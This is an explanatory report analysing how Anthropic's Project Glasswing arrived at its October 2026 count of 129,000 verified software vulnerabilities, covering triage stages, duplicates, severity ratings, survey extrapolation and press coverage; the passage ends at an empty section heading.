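# Project Glasswing's count of 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities

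## Project Glasswing and how a software flaw comes to be counted

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic said that partners in Project Glasswing, its program for finding software flaws with its Claude Mythos models, had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The number comes from a survey of some of the partners, according to Reuters (*Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, 2026).

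A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to make software do something it should not allow, such as hand over a password file or run the attacker's own commands. Most programming mistakes, such as a button in the wrong color, put nobody at risk. The work of telling the two apart passes from the model to security researchers and then to the programmers who maintain the code. A total therefore means little unless the reader knows at which of these stages the flaws were counted.

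### The program and its two streams of work

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. It had concluded that AI models, including its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, could now find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Attackers could use the same skill, so Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to organizations that write or run important software, to let them repair their systems first. The launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and in June Anthropic extended the offer to about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

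Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. It described two flaws as early examples of what the model could do. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. The other was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

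Partners use the model to scan their own systems, while Anthropic scans open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic tracks what happens to the open-source findings on a public dashboard, which it updated on November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). No comparable public record exists for the partners' findings. Partners at first asked for confidentiality agreements, Tech Brew reported, and Anthropic later loosened them so that partners could share more of what they had learned.

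The streams can also overlap. Anthropic told the additional organizations that they could scan open-source code as well as their own, so a partner and Anthropic may both examine the same project.

### One flaw, from candidate to installed patch

Suppose thousands of photo apps and websites rely on one open-source library to open image files. An image file can carry a title. The library sets aside 32 bytes of memory for it, but the programmer forgot to check the title's length, so a longer title overwrites the neighboring memory. An attacker who carefully chooses the extra bytes can crash the app and may be able to take control of it. Many of the published entries on Anthropic's dashboard are mistakes of this type.

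Claude reads the code and reports that an overlong title might overwrite memory. The suspected flaw is now a candidate, which the glossary of Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it. Claude also gives a first estimate of how serious the problem is.

Somebody then tries to trigger the suspected flaw. For open-source findings, this is usually a researcher at one of six outside security firms engaged by Anthropic, and occasionally an Anthropic staff member. The researcher builds the library and gives it an image with an extremely long title. If the library crashes, the researcher has reproduced the flaw, but if an earlier piece of code rejects the image, the candidate was a false alarm.

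Reproduction is the first part of triage, the process of checking whether a candidate is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. A firm can confirm a flaw that nobody will ever fix because programs rarely reach the faulty code or its maintainers never promised to protect against that sort of attack. Anthropic still counts these flaws in its true positive rate, the share of reviewed findings that the firms confirm as real.

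The rate also includes duplicates, which are findings that repeat a flaw already on the list or already known to others. Claude may have found the missing length check twice, once through the code that opens files and once through the code that prints them, and filed two candidates for one mistake. Or a stranger may have reported it to the project last month. Reviewers look for such repeats, but they find some only later. Three totals on the dashboard were lower in November than in October, mainly because Anthropic had discovered that many flaws it had already reported were repeats of its other findings. Its disclosure ledger, the public list of these findings, had 2 entries labeled "duplicate" in early September and about 1,670 in early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by a company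 that sells vulnerability data.

Severity is a rating of how much harm a flaw could do: low, medium, high or critical. Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer (the person or group responsible for the project) may each rate an open-source finding, and their ratings may differ. Claude might rate the image flaw high because an attacker could run code through it, the firm might say medium because the victim has to open a file first, and the maintainer might say low because most apps shorten titles anyway. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree, Anthropic's policy is generally to defer to the maintainer. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report of May 22, states that reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source candidates that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as high or critical.

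The firm or Anthropic now reports the flaw privately to the maintainer. Under this practice, called coordinated disclosure, the finder allows time for a fix before publishing the details, because early publication would give attackers instructions while every user was still exposed. The deadline is 90 days for reports that Anthropic sends before January 1, 2027. For later reports, the company aims for 30 days for critical and high flaws and 45 for the rest, or the release of a fix if that comes sooner, according to Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. Until then, the ledger neither names the project nor describes the flaw. Outsiders see only the date of the entry and a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the description of the flaw. Once Anthropic or the firm has sent the report, they also see the finding's status,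 severity ratings and date of discovery. The hash does not reveal the description, but anyone can use it later to check that Anthropic has not altered the description.

Some reports skip triage because maintainers ask for the candidates as they are. Anthropic warns that its direct reports may contain false positives, so a flaw can be "reported" without anyone having confirmed it.

The maintainer then also judges the finding, and may reject what the finder confirmed. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, recounts that Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, and his colleagues spent hours on five findings that had arrived as "confirmed" and were left with one low-severity vulnerability.

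If the maintainer of the image library accepts the report, the flaw may receive a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue that security teams use to learn what they need to update. An authorized body assigns the number, but Anthropic lets the maintainer decide whether to publish a security advisory, and some maintainers release the fix without one. The maintainer is also responsible for writing and releasing the fix, called a patch. In May Anthropic said that patching a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average.

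A patch protects only the people who install it. The makers of the photo apps have to adopt the corrected library, their users have to update the apps, and hardly anyone tells the maintainer when they have. Anthropic's dashboard tracks a flaw only until its patch is released, and Anthropic cautions there that release does not guarantee wide installation.

### What becomes of 100 candidates

Suppose one scan of several open-source projects yields 100 candidates, and somebody looks at the results a few months later. All the numbers here are invented.

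| What one counts | Total | What has dropped out since the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | |
| Candidates that a person has reviewed | 50 | 50 that reviewers have not reached |
| Confirmed as real | 45 | 5 false alarms |
| Separate and previously unknown flaws | 40 | 5 duplicates |
| Reported to maintainers | 30 | 10 still waiting for someone to write and send the report |
| Accepted by maintainers | 24 | 6 that maintainers do not regard as vulnerabilities |
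| Patched | 12 | 12 that maintainers are still working on |
| Patch installed by most users | 5 | 7 whose patches most users have yet to install |

Someone could report that the scan found 100, 45, 24 or 12 flaws, and could defend any of these totals by naming the stage it comes from. Counting by severity or by CVE gives other totals. If reviewers rate 25 of the 40 separate flaws as high or critical, someone announcing the number of serious flaws would report 25, though the model might have rated 70 of the original 100 that highly. If maintainers obtain CVEs for 8 of the 12 patched flaws, someone who searches the public catalogue will find 8.

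The true positive rate in this example is 90 percent, because reviewers confirmed 45 of the 50 candidates they examined. Applying that rate to the other 50 gives an estimate of 90 real flaws among all 100 candidates, which is safe only if the reviewed half resembles the rest. Anthropic's reviewed findings are not a random sample, because it gives priority to those rated critical or high. In October, people had been able to review about 6,000 of Anthropic's more than 29,000 open-source candidates, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

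Direct reports can push the "reported" total, in the middle of the table, above the number of confirmed flaws. Suppose one maintainer asks for everything the model produced, and Anthropic sends 20 unreviewed candidates on top of the 30 finished reports. This raises the "reported" total to 50 without adding to the number of confirmed flaws.

### How one flaw can count as two

Repeats are easier to catch within a single list, where one organization holds all the entries, than across lists. A bank and a cloud company that use the same image library might each scan it and record the missing length check as a finding, and Anthropic's own scan might find it a third time. Each would have counted honestly, but anyone who added up their totals would count one flaw three times unless somebody compared the lists entry by entry. That comparison is difficult because organizations have good reason not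 to share descriptions of flaws they haven't fixed.

It is also somewhat unclear what counts as one flaw. If a programmer copied the faulty lines into three places, a reviewer could count one mistake or three. The same ambiguity appears on the dashboard, where a single finding can have two CVEs. One finding in the operating system FreeBSD has two CVEs and combines two faults, one in terminal handling and one in memory management. A finding in the cryptography library wolfSSL also has two CVEs but only one description.

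Counting identifiers can also count the same flaw twice. The code-hosting site GitHub has its own security advisories, and a flaw can have both a GitHub advisory and a CVE. The dashboard's total of 733 identifiers in early November combined 230 CVEs with 503 GitHub advisories, so it is not a count of 733 distinct flaws.

### Flaws in a company's private code

If the missing length check is in a program that a bank wrote for itself and runs on its own servers, the stages are much the same, but the bank makes nearly all the decisions. Its staff check the candidate, rate its severity, and write and install the patch. A contractor may help with the checking; Anthropic wrote in June that Glasswing members were working with third parties on triage. The bank has no outside maintainer to tell it that the flaw is trivial or was never a vulnerability.

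In May, Anthropic reported that business customers of Claude Security, a scanning tool built on its public models, had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said they were faster than open-source projects largely because the companies were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteer maintainers.

It also leaves little for outsiders to see. A CVE tells people who run a piece of software that they need to update it. When only the company that wrote a program uses it, nobody else needs the fix, so the company usually has no need of a CVE and may prefer not to publicize the mistake. The same is true of flaws that a company catches before it releases a product. Large software makers do routinely publish CVEs for products already in use, because customers must install the patch. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco have code of both kinds. As KIberblick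 points out, the flaws they find in their own software and quietly patch do not appear on Anthropic's ledger either. A missing CVE is therefore poor evidence against a partner's count, since a real flaw in private code and a false alarm would both lack one.

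## The October 2026 figure: 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from a survey of partners

The figure of 129,000 comes from Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an October 6 announcement about who may use the company's models for security work. The announcement also reports that Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 verified vulnerabilities between April and October. More than 33,000 "of these verified vulnerabilities" had so far been rated high or critical.

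The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the count "likely an undercount" because it rested on "survey data from only a subset of Glasswing partners". Anthropic added that it expected "the true impact to be at least five times higher".

The partners' count and Anthropic's own add up to 134,500, and 96 percent of that total comes from the survey. The two counts cover different periods, since the partners' count ends in July and Anthropic's continues into October.

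### The announcement and how the press worded it

Until October, Anthropic ran the Cyber Verification Program alongside Project Glasswing. The program gave vetted security teams the Claude Opus and Sonnet models with some safeguards loosened. The models Anthropic sells to everyone block most security work.

In June, Anthropic said it planned to offer Mythos-class capabilities to many more organizations through the Cyber Verification Program. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, which Anthropic posted on August 21, 2026, repeated the plan. The post gave no count of the partners' findings, although the period covered by the survey had already ended.

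The October announcement merged the two programs into one with three tiers. Defense Access is for work such as responding to break-ins and analyzing malicious software. Red Team Access also allows authorized test attacks on an organization's own systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards. Reuters describes it as a tier for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet applicants for this tier. According to Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing Glasswing members move into this tier and need no new approval for current models.

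The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 hacking tasks with Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards blocked 46 under the Defense Access tier and none under the Red Team Access tier. For users outside the program, they blocked every task at the first prompt.

The "verification" in the program's name refers to checking who applicants are and what work they do. It is unrelated to the "verified" in "verified vulnerabilities", which appears in the same announcement.

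Anthropic published the number while inviting more organizations to apply for access to its strongest models, and a large number helps make the case for applying. That is a reason to ask how Anthropic arrived at the number, but it is not evidence that the number is wrong. Two days later, when launching a wider security effort called the Cyber Mission, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that partners had "uncovered many vulnerabilities" but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

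News outlets shortened the claim in different ways. Reuters opened its story with "more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities" that the project had "helped uncover", and gave the exact figure and the word "verified" in the next paragraph. It described the source as a survey of "a limited number of partners", which sounds smaller than Anthropic's "subset", which could mean nearly all of them. The Hacker News put "Glasswing Finds 129,000 Flaws" in its headline and wrote in the article that Anthropic "claimed" the number. The article's description for search engines says that Project Glasswing itself verified the flaws, which goes further than the sentences the article quotes. Todd's article for the trade site SecureWorld, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, stressed the experts' view that repairing flaws remains the bottleneck, however fast the models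 find them.

A reader who saw only the headlines would have missed that the number came from a survey.

### What "verified" could mean

Neither The Hacker News nor Reuters defines "verified". They do not report the wording of the questions, how many partners received the survey, how many answered, or what any single partner said. Neither mentions Anthropic or anyone else checking the answers.

In Anthropic's own count of 5,500, "verified" probably means that a reviewer confirmed the flaw was real, which would include duplicates and flaws that nobody will fix. People had reviewed about 6,000 of Anthropic's open-source candidates by October, and VulnCheck noted a true positive rate of 91.4 percent on the public dashboard in early September. Multiplying the two gives just under 5,500.

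The partners may have used the same test, a stricter one or a looser one, and different partners may have used different tests. A partner could call a flaw verified when an engineer has triggered it, when a manager has added the repair to a work list, or when the patch is finished. It could also rely on the model, which can often write and run a working demonstration of the flaw without human help.

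These choices can change a total severalfold. Suppose two partners each scan their own code and get 1,000 candidates of equal quality. The first counts every flaw for which the model produced a working demonstration, and reports 700. The second counts only the flaws its engineers have agreed to repair, and reports 250. The survey total is 950. The same findings would have totaled 1,400 if both partners had used the first rule, or 500 if both had used the second.

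KIberblick advises software teams to treat a report without a reproducible demonstration as only a candidate. That would be a sensible minimum for the survey too, but a demonstration can show that a program crashes on a malformed file without showing that an attacker could get such a file to the program. For a partner's private code, the partner that reports the count also decides whether an attacker could do so.

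The partners' speed is another clue. They verified 129,000 flaws in about four months, or more than 30,000 a month. Anthropic's open-source effort, with six outside firms doing most of the checking, verified 5,500 in about six months, or about 900 a month. The partners were about 35 times as fast at the step that Anthropic says limits its pace.

The partners' size and familiarity with the code explain part of the gap. They include some of the largest software companies in the world, and their engineers were mostly checking code they already knew, while an outside reviewer has to learn how an unfamiliar project works before judging anything. Completing 129,000 checks in four months would take about 190 people working full time if each check took an hour, or about 1,500 if each took a working day. Companies the size of Amazon, Google and Microsoft could together assign that many people.

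It would still be a large effort, and smaller partners could not have matched it. A regional hospital group with three security engineers, for example, cannot spend a day on each of 3,000 findings. Some partners probably relied on automated checks for at least part of their count, perhaps with a person reviewing the most serious cases. Such checks can confirm that a mistake exists, because a program that reliably crashes on a given input has one. They are less reliable for judging whether the mistake matters and whether somebody has already reported it.

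### How many of the flaws are serious

Anthropic's phrase "of these verified vulnerabilities" follows both the partners' count and its own, so the 33,000 rated high or critical most naturally belong to the combined 134,500, or 24.5 percent of it. If Anthropic meant only the partners' vulnerabilities, the share is 25.6 percent. The first reading leaves the partners' own share uncertain. If all 5,500 of Anthropic's vulnerabilities were among the 33,000, the partners would account for the other 27,500, or 21 percent of their total. On either reading, about 21 to 26 percent of the partners' vulnerabilities were rated high or critical.

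The words "so far" imply that partners had not yet rated some of the flaws, and the reports do not give the number. The roughly 96,000 partner flaws outside the 33,000 serious ones may be medium or low, or may be unrated. If partners had rated every flaw, about a quarter would be serious. If they had rated only half (64,500), about 51 percent of the rated flaws would be serious, and Anthropic could announce a much higher number of serious flaws a few months later without any partner having found a new one.

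Missing survey answers would have the same effect. A partner that reported 10,000 flaws but left the severity question blank would add 10,000 to the total and none to the 33,000.

It is also unclear who rated the flaws' severity. KIberblick mentions an analysis of open-source findings, cited by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5 percent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If the partners had passed on Claude's ratings for everything they found, the survey would probably have counted far more than 33,000 serious flaws. Either people lowered many of the ratings, or most of the flaws had no rating that the survey counted, or the partners' flaws were milder. The comparison is rough because Anthropic sends the findings that look most serious to its reviewers first, while a partner fixing its own software may also look for minor ones.

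Published flaws show a similar contrast. By late September, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity had listed 300 vulnerabilities discovered by Anthropic or Project Glasswing. The Hacker News reports that 39 were critical, 141 high, 81 medium and 18 low, which leaves 21 unaccounted for. High and critical flaws make up 60 percent of the list, more than twice their share of Anthropic's October total. Finders and maintainers tend to publish the worst flaws sooner, so the list probably overstates how serious a typical finding is.

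Severity is harder to compare across organizations when the code is private. The same missing length check might be rated critical in a bank's payment system, which accepts files from strangers, and low in a tool that five employees use to print labels. Partners may therefore have meant different things by "high", even if each was right about its own systems.

### Flaws that more than one partner reported

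To count a flaw only once when several partners reported it, Anthropic would have to compare the partners' descriptions of the flaws. A survey that asks only for totals does not collect those descriptions. The reports on the announcement do not say whether Anthropic made this comparison.

Overlap between partners' reports could shrink the total noticeably, but only if much of it concerns shared code. Suppose a fifth of the 129,000, or 25,800, concern shared open-source software, and two partners on average reported each of those flaws. Shared code would then contain 12,900 separate flaws, and the total would drop to about 116,000. Even if ten partners had reported each one, the total would stay above 103,000, because the other four fifths would be in code that only one partner has. If shared code accounted for three fifths and three partners had reported each flaw there, about 77,000 separate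 flaws would remain.

Knowing how the vulnerabilities split between private and shared code would therefore be more useful than guessing how often partners reported the same ones, but the announcement as reported doesn't give that split. Project Glasswing's purpose suggests that most were in private code, since Anthropic gave partners the model mainly to fix their own systems, though it let some of them scan open-source software too.

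Given the total of 129,000 alone, it seems unlikely that most of the flaws were public. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs from all finders worldwide between January and early November. Even if the partners had found all of those, more than 35,000 of their flaws would have had no CVE of their own. This is consistent with a count made up largely of flaws that were in private code, in products not yet on sale, or not yet patched.

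A single partner's count may also contain repeats. VulnCheck found that about 4.4 percent of all entries in Anthropic's open-source ledger were labeled "duplicate" in November. The same rate among the partners would remove about 5,700 flaws from the total. The true rate could well be higher, since reviewers had not yet reached most of the ledger, and Anthropic had identified nearly all of the duplicates only in the preceding two months. A partner that answered a survey soon after July would have had little time to find its duplicates.

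Anthropic's own 5,500 could overlap with the partners' findings too, but at most this would bring the combined 134,500 back down to 129,000.

### "At least five times higher"

Anthropic expects "the true impact" to be at least five times higher, and it is not obvious what the multiplication applies to. If it applies to the partners' vulnerabilities, it gives 645,000. In the original wording, however, the sentence comes directly after the one about severity, so Anthropic may have meant the 33,000, which would give 165,000 high or critical flaws. Reuters took the statement to cover all the figures. "Impact" could also mean something other than a number of flaws, such as harm prevented, and then there is nothing to multiply. (Read strictly, "five times higher" even means six times as many, but few people use the phrase that way.)

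The figure that needs testing is 645,000, which is almost seven times the number of CVEs published worldwide in 2026 by early November.

The simplest way to reach a factor of five is to assume that the partners who didn't answer found as many flaws, on average, as those who did. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that about 200 groups would have access after the expansion in June. If a fifth of them answered, those 40 partners found an average of 3,225 flaws each. The other 160 would have found 516,000 more, for a total of 645,000. A factor of "at least" five would mean that 40 or fewer partners answered. This is a reconstruction, since the reports on the announcement do not explain how Anthropic chose the factor.

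The assumption is weak because partners had the model for different lengths of time. Only about 50 of the 200, by CyberScoop's count, were in the program from the start. They had almost four months with the model before the end of July, while the partners who joined in June had two at most. A power company that received access in June may have spent much of that time on contracts, security checks and deciding what to scan first. Early partners are also more likely to have had results to report when the survey arrived. If all 40 respondents came from the original group, and every partner found flaws at the same monthly rate, the total for all 200 partners would be about 403,000, or about three times the survey figure.

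A bigger problem is that the partners range from companies with huge amounts of code to organizations with very little. A few partners can therefore account for most of the findings, leaving the average far from what almost all the others found. Suppose two of the 40 respondents found 50,000 flaws each. The other 38 would have found 29,000 between them, or about 760 each. If the 160 partners who didn't answer resemble those 38, they would have found about 122,000, making the true total about 251,000, less than twice the survey figure.

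On the other hand, a factor of five would be too small if the largest software makers had stayed out of the survey, perhaps because their lawyers objected. The table compares these cases. Its inputs are invented, except for the survey total and the approximate number of partners.

| Assumption (40 of 200 partners answered) | Found by the other 160 | True total | Multiple of the survey figure |
|---|---|---|---|
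| Every partner found the same number | 516,000 | 645,000 | 5.0 |
| Every partner found flaws at the same monthly rate, and all 40 respondents joined in April | 274,000 | 403,000 | 3.1 |
| Two respondents found 50,000 each, and the other 160 resemble the remaining 38 | 122,000 | 251,000 | 1.9 |
| Two partners that did not answer found 100,000 each, and the rest match the respondents' average | 710,000 | 839,000 | 6.5 |

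Anthropic may have had a better method than counting partners. It runs the model and charges for its use, so it could know roughly how much scanning each partner did. If the respondents accounted for a fifth of total usage, a factor of five would be much more reasonable, because each partner would be weighted by how much it scanned. Even then, partners differ in how many flaws they find for the same amount of scanning, and in how many of those they verify.

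With the number of respondents and the two or three largest answers, readers could tell most of these cases apart. Anthropic could publish both without naming a partner or describing any flaw. For now, "at least five times" is the company's expectation, and the "at least" is hard to justify when reasonable assumptions lead to factors of two or three.

### Whether 129,000 is too low or too high

The figure of 129,000 is almost certainly lower than the total that all partners verified by their own standards, but it could easily be higher than the number of separate flaws that an independent reviewer would confirm.

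The figure may be an undercount because it omits partners missing from the survey, who surely found some vulnerabilities, though the number is unknown. The count also ends in July, but partners kept their access after that, and the many organizations that joined in June were just getting started. On August 21, Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its scanning product for business customers, and the count excludes flaws found that way too.

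A count of verified vulnerabilities also leaves out any real flaws that partners discarded before verifying them. Zorz (2026), in *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*, reports a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of the large companies closed or set aside findings they had not confirmed, while their backlogs grew. The survey was not about Project Glasswing, and companies that volunteered for such a program may be more diligent than most. But the temptation to discard unchecked findings is greater when a model produces them faster than people can check them.

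The main reason to suspect an overcount is the way the flaws were checked. Partners reported their own findings under a definition that outsiders cannot see, and some flaws may be counted several times. Curl, the data-transfer tool whose developers had already cut five "confirmed" findings down to one, shows what can happen when findings go out without human review. VulnCheck reports that curl later published 34 reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner. Curl's developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine. KIberblick traces these numbers to a LinkedIn post by curl's lead developer.

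The curl example is a pessimistic guide to the partners' accuracy. Security researchers have combed through curl for years, so it has few serious flaws left and false alarms make up more of what a scanner reports. The reports from Anthropic's scanner also come with no claim that anyone has verified them. A partner that had an engineer confirm each flaw should have counted a much smaller share of false alarms, though one that counted the model's reports largely without checking them might have done no better than curl.

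It is also unclear which flaws the partners credited to the model. Large companies run many scanning tools and employ people who look for flaws full time. If Anthropic asked a partner how many vulnerabilities it had found during the program, the partner could have reported only those Mythos found or everything its security team confirmed in those months. Reuters' phrase "helped uncover" would fit either count.

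Finally, a verified flaw may never have endangered anyone. If a company scans a program a week before releasing it and repairs 40 flaws, all 40 belong in the count, even though no customer ever ran the faulty version. Defenders should hope to catch flaws this early, but it means the total cannot be read as 129,000 flaws that attackers could have used in April. Multiplying the total by five does not make it a better measure of that danger.

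## The April and May 2026 figures, and how much the count grew

Before the October survey, Anthropic reported "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities on April 7 and more than ten thousand on May 22. The May figure covers only flaws rated high or critical, while the October total of 129,000 covers flaws of every severity, so the roughly thirteenfold difference between them is not a reliable measure of how much the count grew.

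### From "thousands" to ten thousand

The April figure describes Anthropic's own work and not its partners'. In the launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Further down, it wrote that it had used the model over the previous few weeks to identify thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws the software's developers don't yet know about), "many of them critical". The second statement, unlike the first, allows for milder flaws among the thousands. Anthropic did not give an exact number in the announcement or state how many of the flaws a person had checked.

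Many partners had been using the model for several weeks by then, but Anthropic did not say how many vulnerabilities they had found. Without an April figure for partners, growth in their count can't be calculated.

Anthropic gave the first partner figure in its progress report of May 22. It wrote that after one month, most of its roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software, and that together the partners had found more than ten thousand, an average of about 200 each.

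A less precise sentence near the top of the report credits the 10,000 to "we and our approximately 50 partners", which could mean that the total includes Anthropic's open-source findings. That is unlikely, because Claude had rated 6,202 open-source candidates high or critical by that date. Subtracting them from 10,000 would leave about 3,800 for the partners, or 76 each, so most partners could not have found hundreds. On June 2, Anthropic also attributed the 10,000 to the partners alone.

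It is less clear whether people had confirmed these flaws. Anthropic called the flaws in its October figure "verified", but in May it wrote only that partners had "found" them. It was more careful about its open-source scan, where it separated what the model "estimates" from what reviewers had confirmed. On a generous reading, the plainer wording could mean that the partners had checked their findings, and some clearly had checked many of them. Cloudflare's team, for instance, knew enough to judge the false positive rate better than that of human testers.

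However, the same report listed verification among the steps that were delaying everyone, and partners were still getting outside help with triage in June. The 10,000 figure probably included both confirmed flaws and ratings nobody had checked yet, in unknown proportions.

*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a June 8 post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, complained that something about the data looked "fishy" and that Anthropic was asking readers to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had said in the May report that describing flaws before users had installed the patches would put those users at risk. That is a sound reason to withhold details of individual flaws, but it does not explain why Anthropic left out how many partners had sent in numbers or what share of the findings a person had confirmed, since neither would have helped an attacker.

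### Press reports that put the 10,000 in open-source projects

Some outlets confused the partners' findings with those from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, which the May report also described. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month* places the 10,000 flaws "across 1,000 open-source projects" in its opening summary and adds that only 97 had patches. The headline also shortens "high- or critical-severity" to "critical".

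The summary conflicts with the article's own figures. The model reported only 6,202 high or critical candidates in those projects, so they cannot contain ten thousand such flaws that it found. Anthropic also described the open-source flaws as coming "in addition to" those the model had found for partners.

Daily Security Review's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Finds 10,000+ CVEs in One Month* makes the same mistake when it contrasts 10,000 candidates with 97 patches and describes the project's target as open-source software. Its headline also wrongly calls the flaws CVEs. CVEs are public identifiers, and Anthropic had said it could not yet disclose most of what its partners had found.

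The confusion makes the partners look far worse at repairs than the evidence supports. Dividing 97 by 10,000 suggests that they had fixed about 1 percent of their serious flaws, but the 97 patches were for flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers. Anthropic published no total for the partners' repairs in May. It also reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox while testing the model, so 97 cannot be the total number of repairs for the whole effort.

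The Next Web applies the open-source scan's confirmation figures to the partners' 10,000 findings as well. It reports that "of those", 1,726 had proved to be real, which sounds as if most of the partners' findings had failed a check or were still waiting for one. Reviewers had confirmed about nine in ten of the serious open-source candidates they examined, and nobody had published a comparable rate for the partners.

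Other reporters kept the counts apart. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the 10,000 figure first, then describes the open-source scan as separate work with its own numbers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* does the same.

Some of the partners' 10,000 vulnerabilities may be in open-source code, since the Linux Foundation is a partner and other partners were also free to scan such code. Anthropic did not publish how many were.

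### June to September

On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. Many worked in fields the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Many were also vendors, companies or nonprofits whose code other organizations depend on. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on a typical partner could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name the new organizations, but sources told CyberScoop that they included the security company Netskope and the data management company Rubrik.

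Each new organization had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it received the model. June 2 is therefore the earliest any of them could have started, and some probably started weeks later.

The announcement of the expansion repeated the May figure of 10,000, and so did *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026), which Quartz last updated on July 3.

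Readers might have expected a new figure in July, because Anthropic had promised at the launch to report within 90 days on what it had learned, including whatever it could disclose about the vulnerabilities fixed. The deadline was July 6. flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026), by a critic of Anthropic's claims, advised organizations to postpone until then any decision that depended on the model's abilities.

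Anthropic does not appear to have published a separate report in July, or any new partner count before October. It could argue that it had kept its promise early, since the May report came 45 days after the launch and described both the lessons learned and the progress of open-source repairs. But that report gave only scattered examples of what partners had fixed, the part of the promise that mattered most for judging the partners' count.

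Anthropic widened access to the newer Claude Mythos 5 on August 21. It was offering the model to business customers through Claude Security and working with security companies to build it into their products. People using these products receive a result, such as a suggested patch, but cannot give the model instructions. Anthropic considered this much safer than direct access because a malicious user could not ask the model for an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organizations that help secure open-source software.

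None of this can explain the growth in the partners' count, because the survey period had ended three weeks earlier. For any later survey, Anthropic would have to decide whether to count flaws that customers find through these products.

A larger number circulated in September, when Garrity (2026) wrote in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings since the launch. Garrity called this the total volume of Glasswing findings, but the number comes from the public dashboard and covers only Anthropic's open-source scan, which had 23,019 candidates in May. Placing it between the partners' 10,000 and 129,000 would make growth look steady, but would mix two unrelated counts.

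### Comparing flaws of the same severity

The published totals differ in nearly every respect that matters for a comparison.

| Published | Total | Who found the flaws | Period | Severity | What Anthropic called them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | "thousands" | Anthropic | A few weeks before the launch | High, or mixed | "found", "identified" |
| May 22 | More than 10,000 | About 50 partners | About the first month or six weeks | High and critical | "found" |
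| October 6 | At least 129,000 | Some of about 200 partners | April to July | All | "verified" |
| October 6 | More than 33,000 | Probably the surveyed partners and Anthropic | April to July for partners, April to October for Anthropic | High and critical | "verified" |

The May figure is best compared with the 33,000, which is 3.3 times as large. The partners' own share of the 33,000 could be as low as 27,500, which would be 2.75 times the May figure. Either way, the count roughly tripled.

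About a quarter of the vulnerabilities in the October total were rated high or critical. If the same share held in May, the 10,000 serious flaws would have been part of about 40,000 flaws of all severities, and the increase to 129,000 would again be about threefold. In Cloudflare's May count, 20 percent of flaws were serious, close enough to a quarter to make this plausible. About four fifths of the apparent increase of 119,000 comes from adding medium, low and unrated flaws, which the May figure left out.

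Even so, the threefold growth is only in the published numbers, and the partners' actual findings may have grown much more. The May figure appears to cover the whole group of about 50, while the October figure leaves out partners who did not answer the survey. Some of the flaws in the October count may also have lacked a rating. Todd notes that fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed how many issues they had patched, so at least one question often went unanswered.

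Stricter checking in October would also hide growth. In the open-source scan, reviewers agreed with Claude's high or critical rating in only 62.4 percent of the cases they examined. If none of the partners' 10,000 ratings had been checked, and they held up at the same rate, about 6,240 would have remained, and the rise to 33,000 would be more than fivefold. That is an extreme case, since at least some partners had checked their findings by May, but it shows how much the growth estimate depends on whether the May findings were "verified", a word Anthropic used in October but not in May.

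### What could explain the rise

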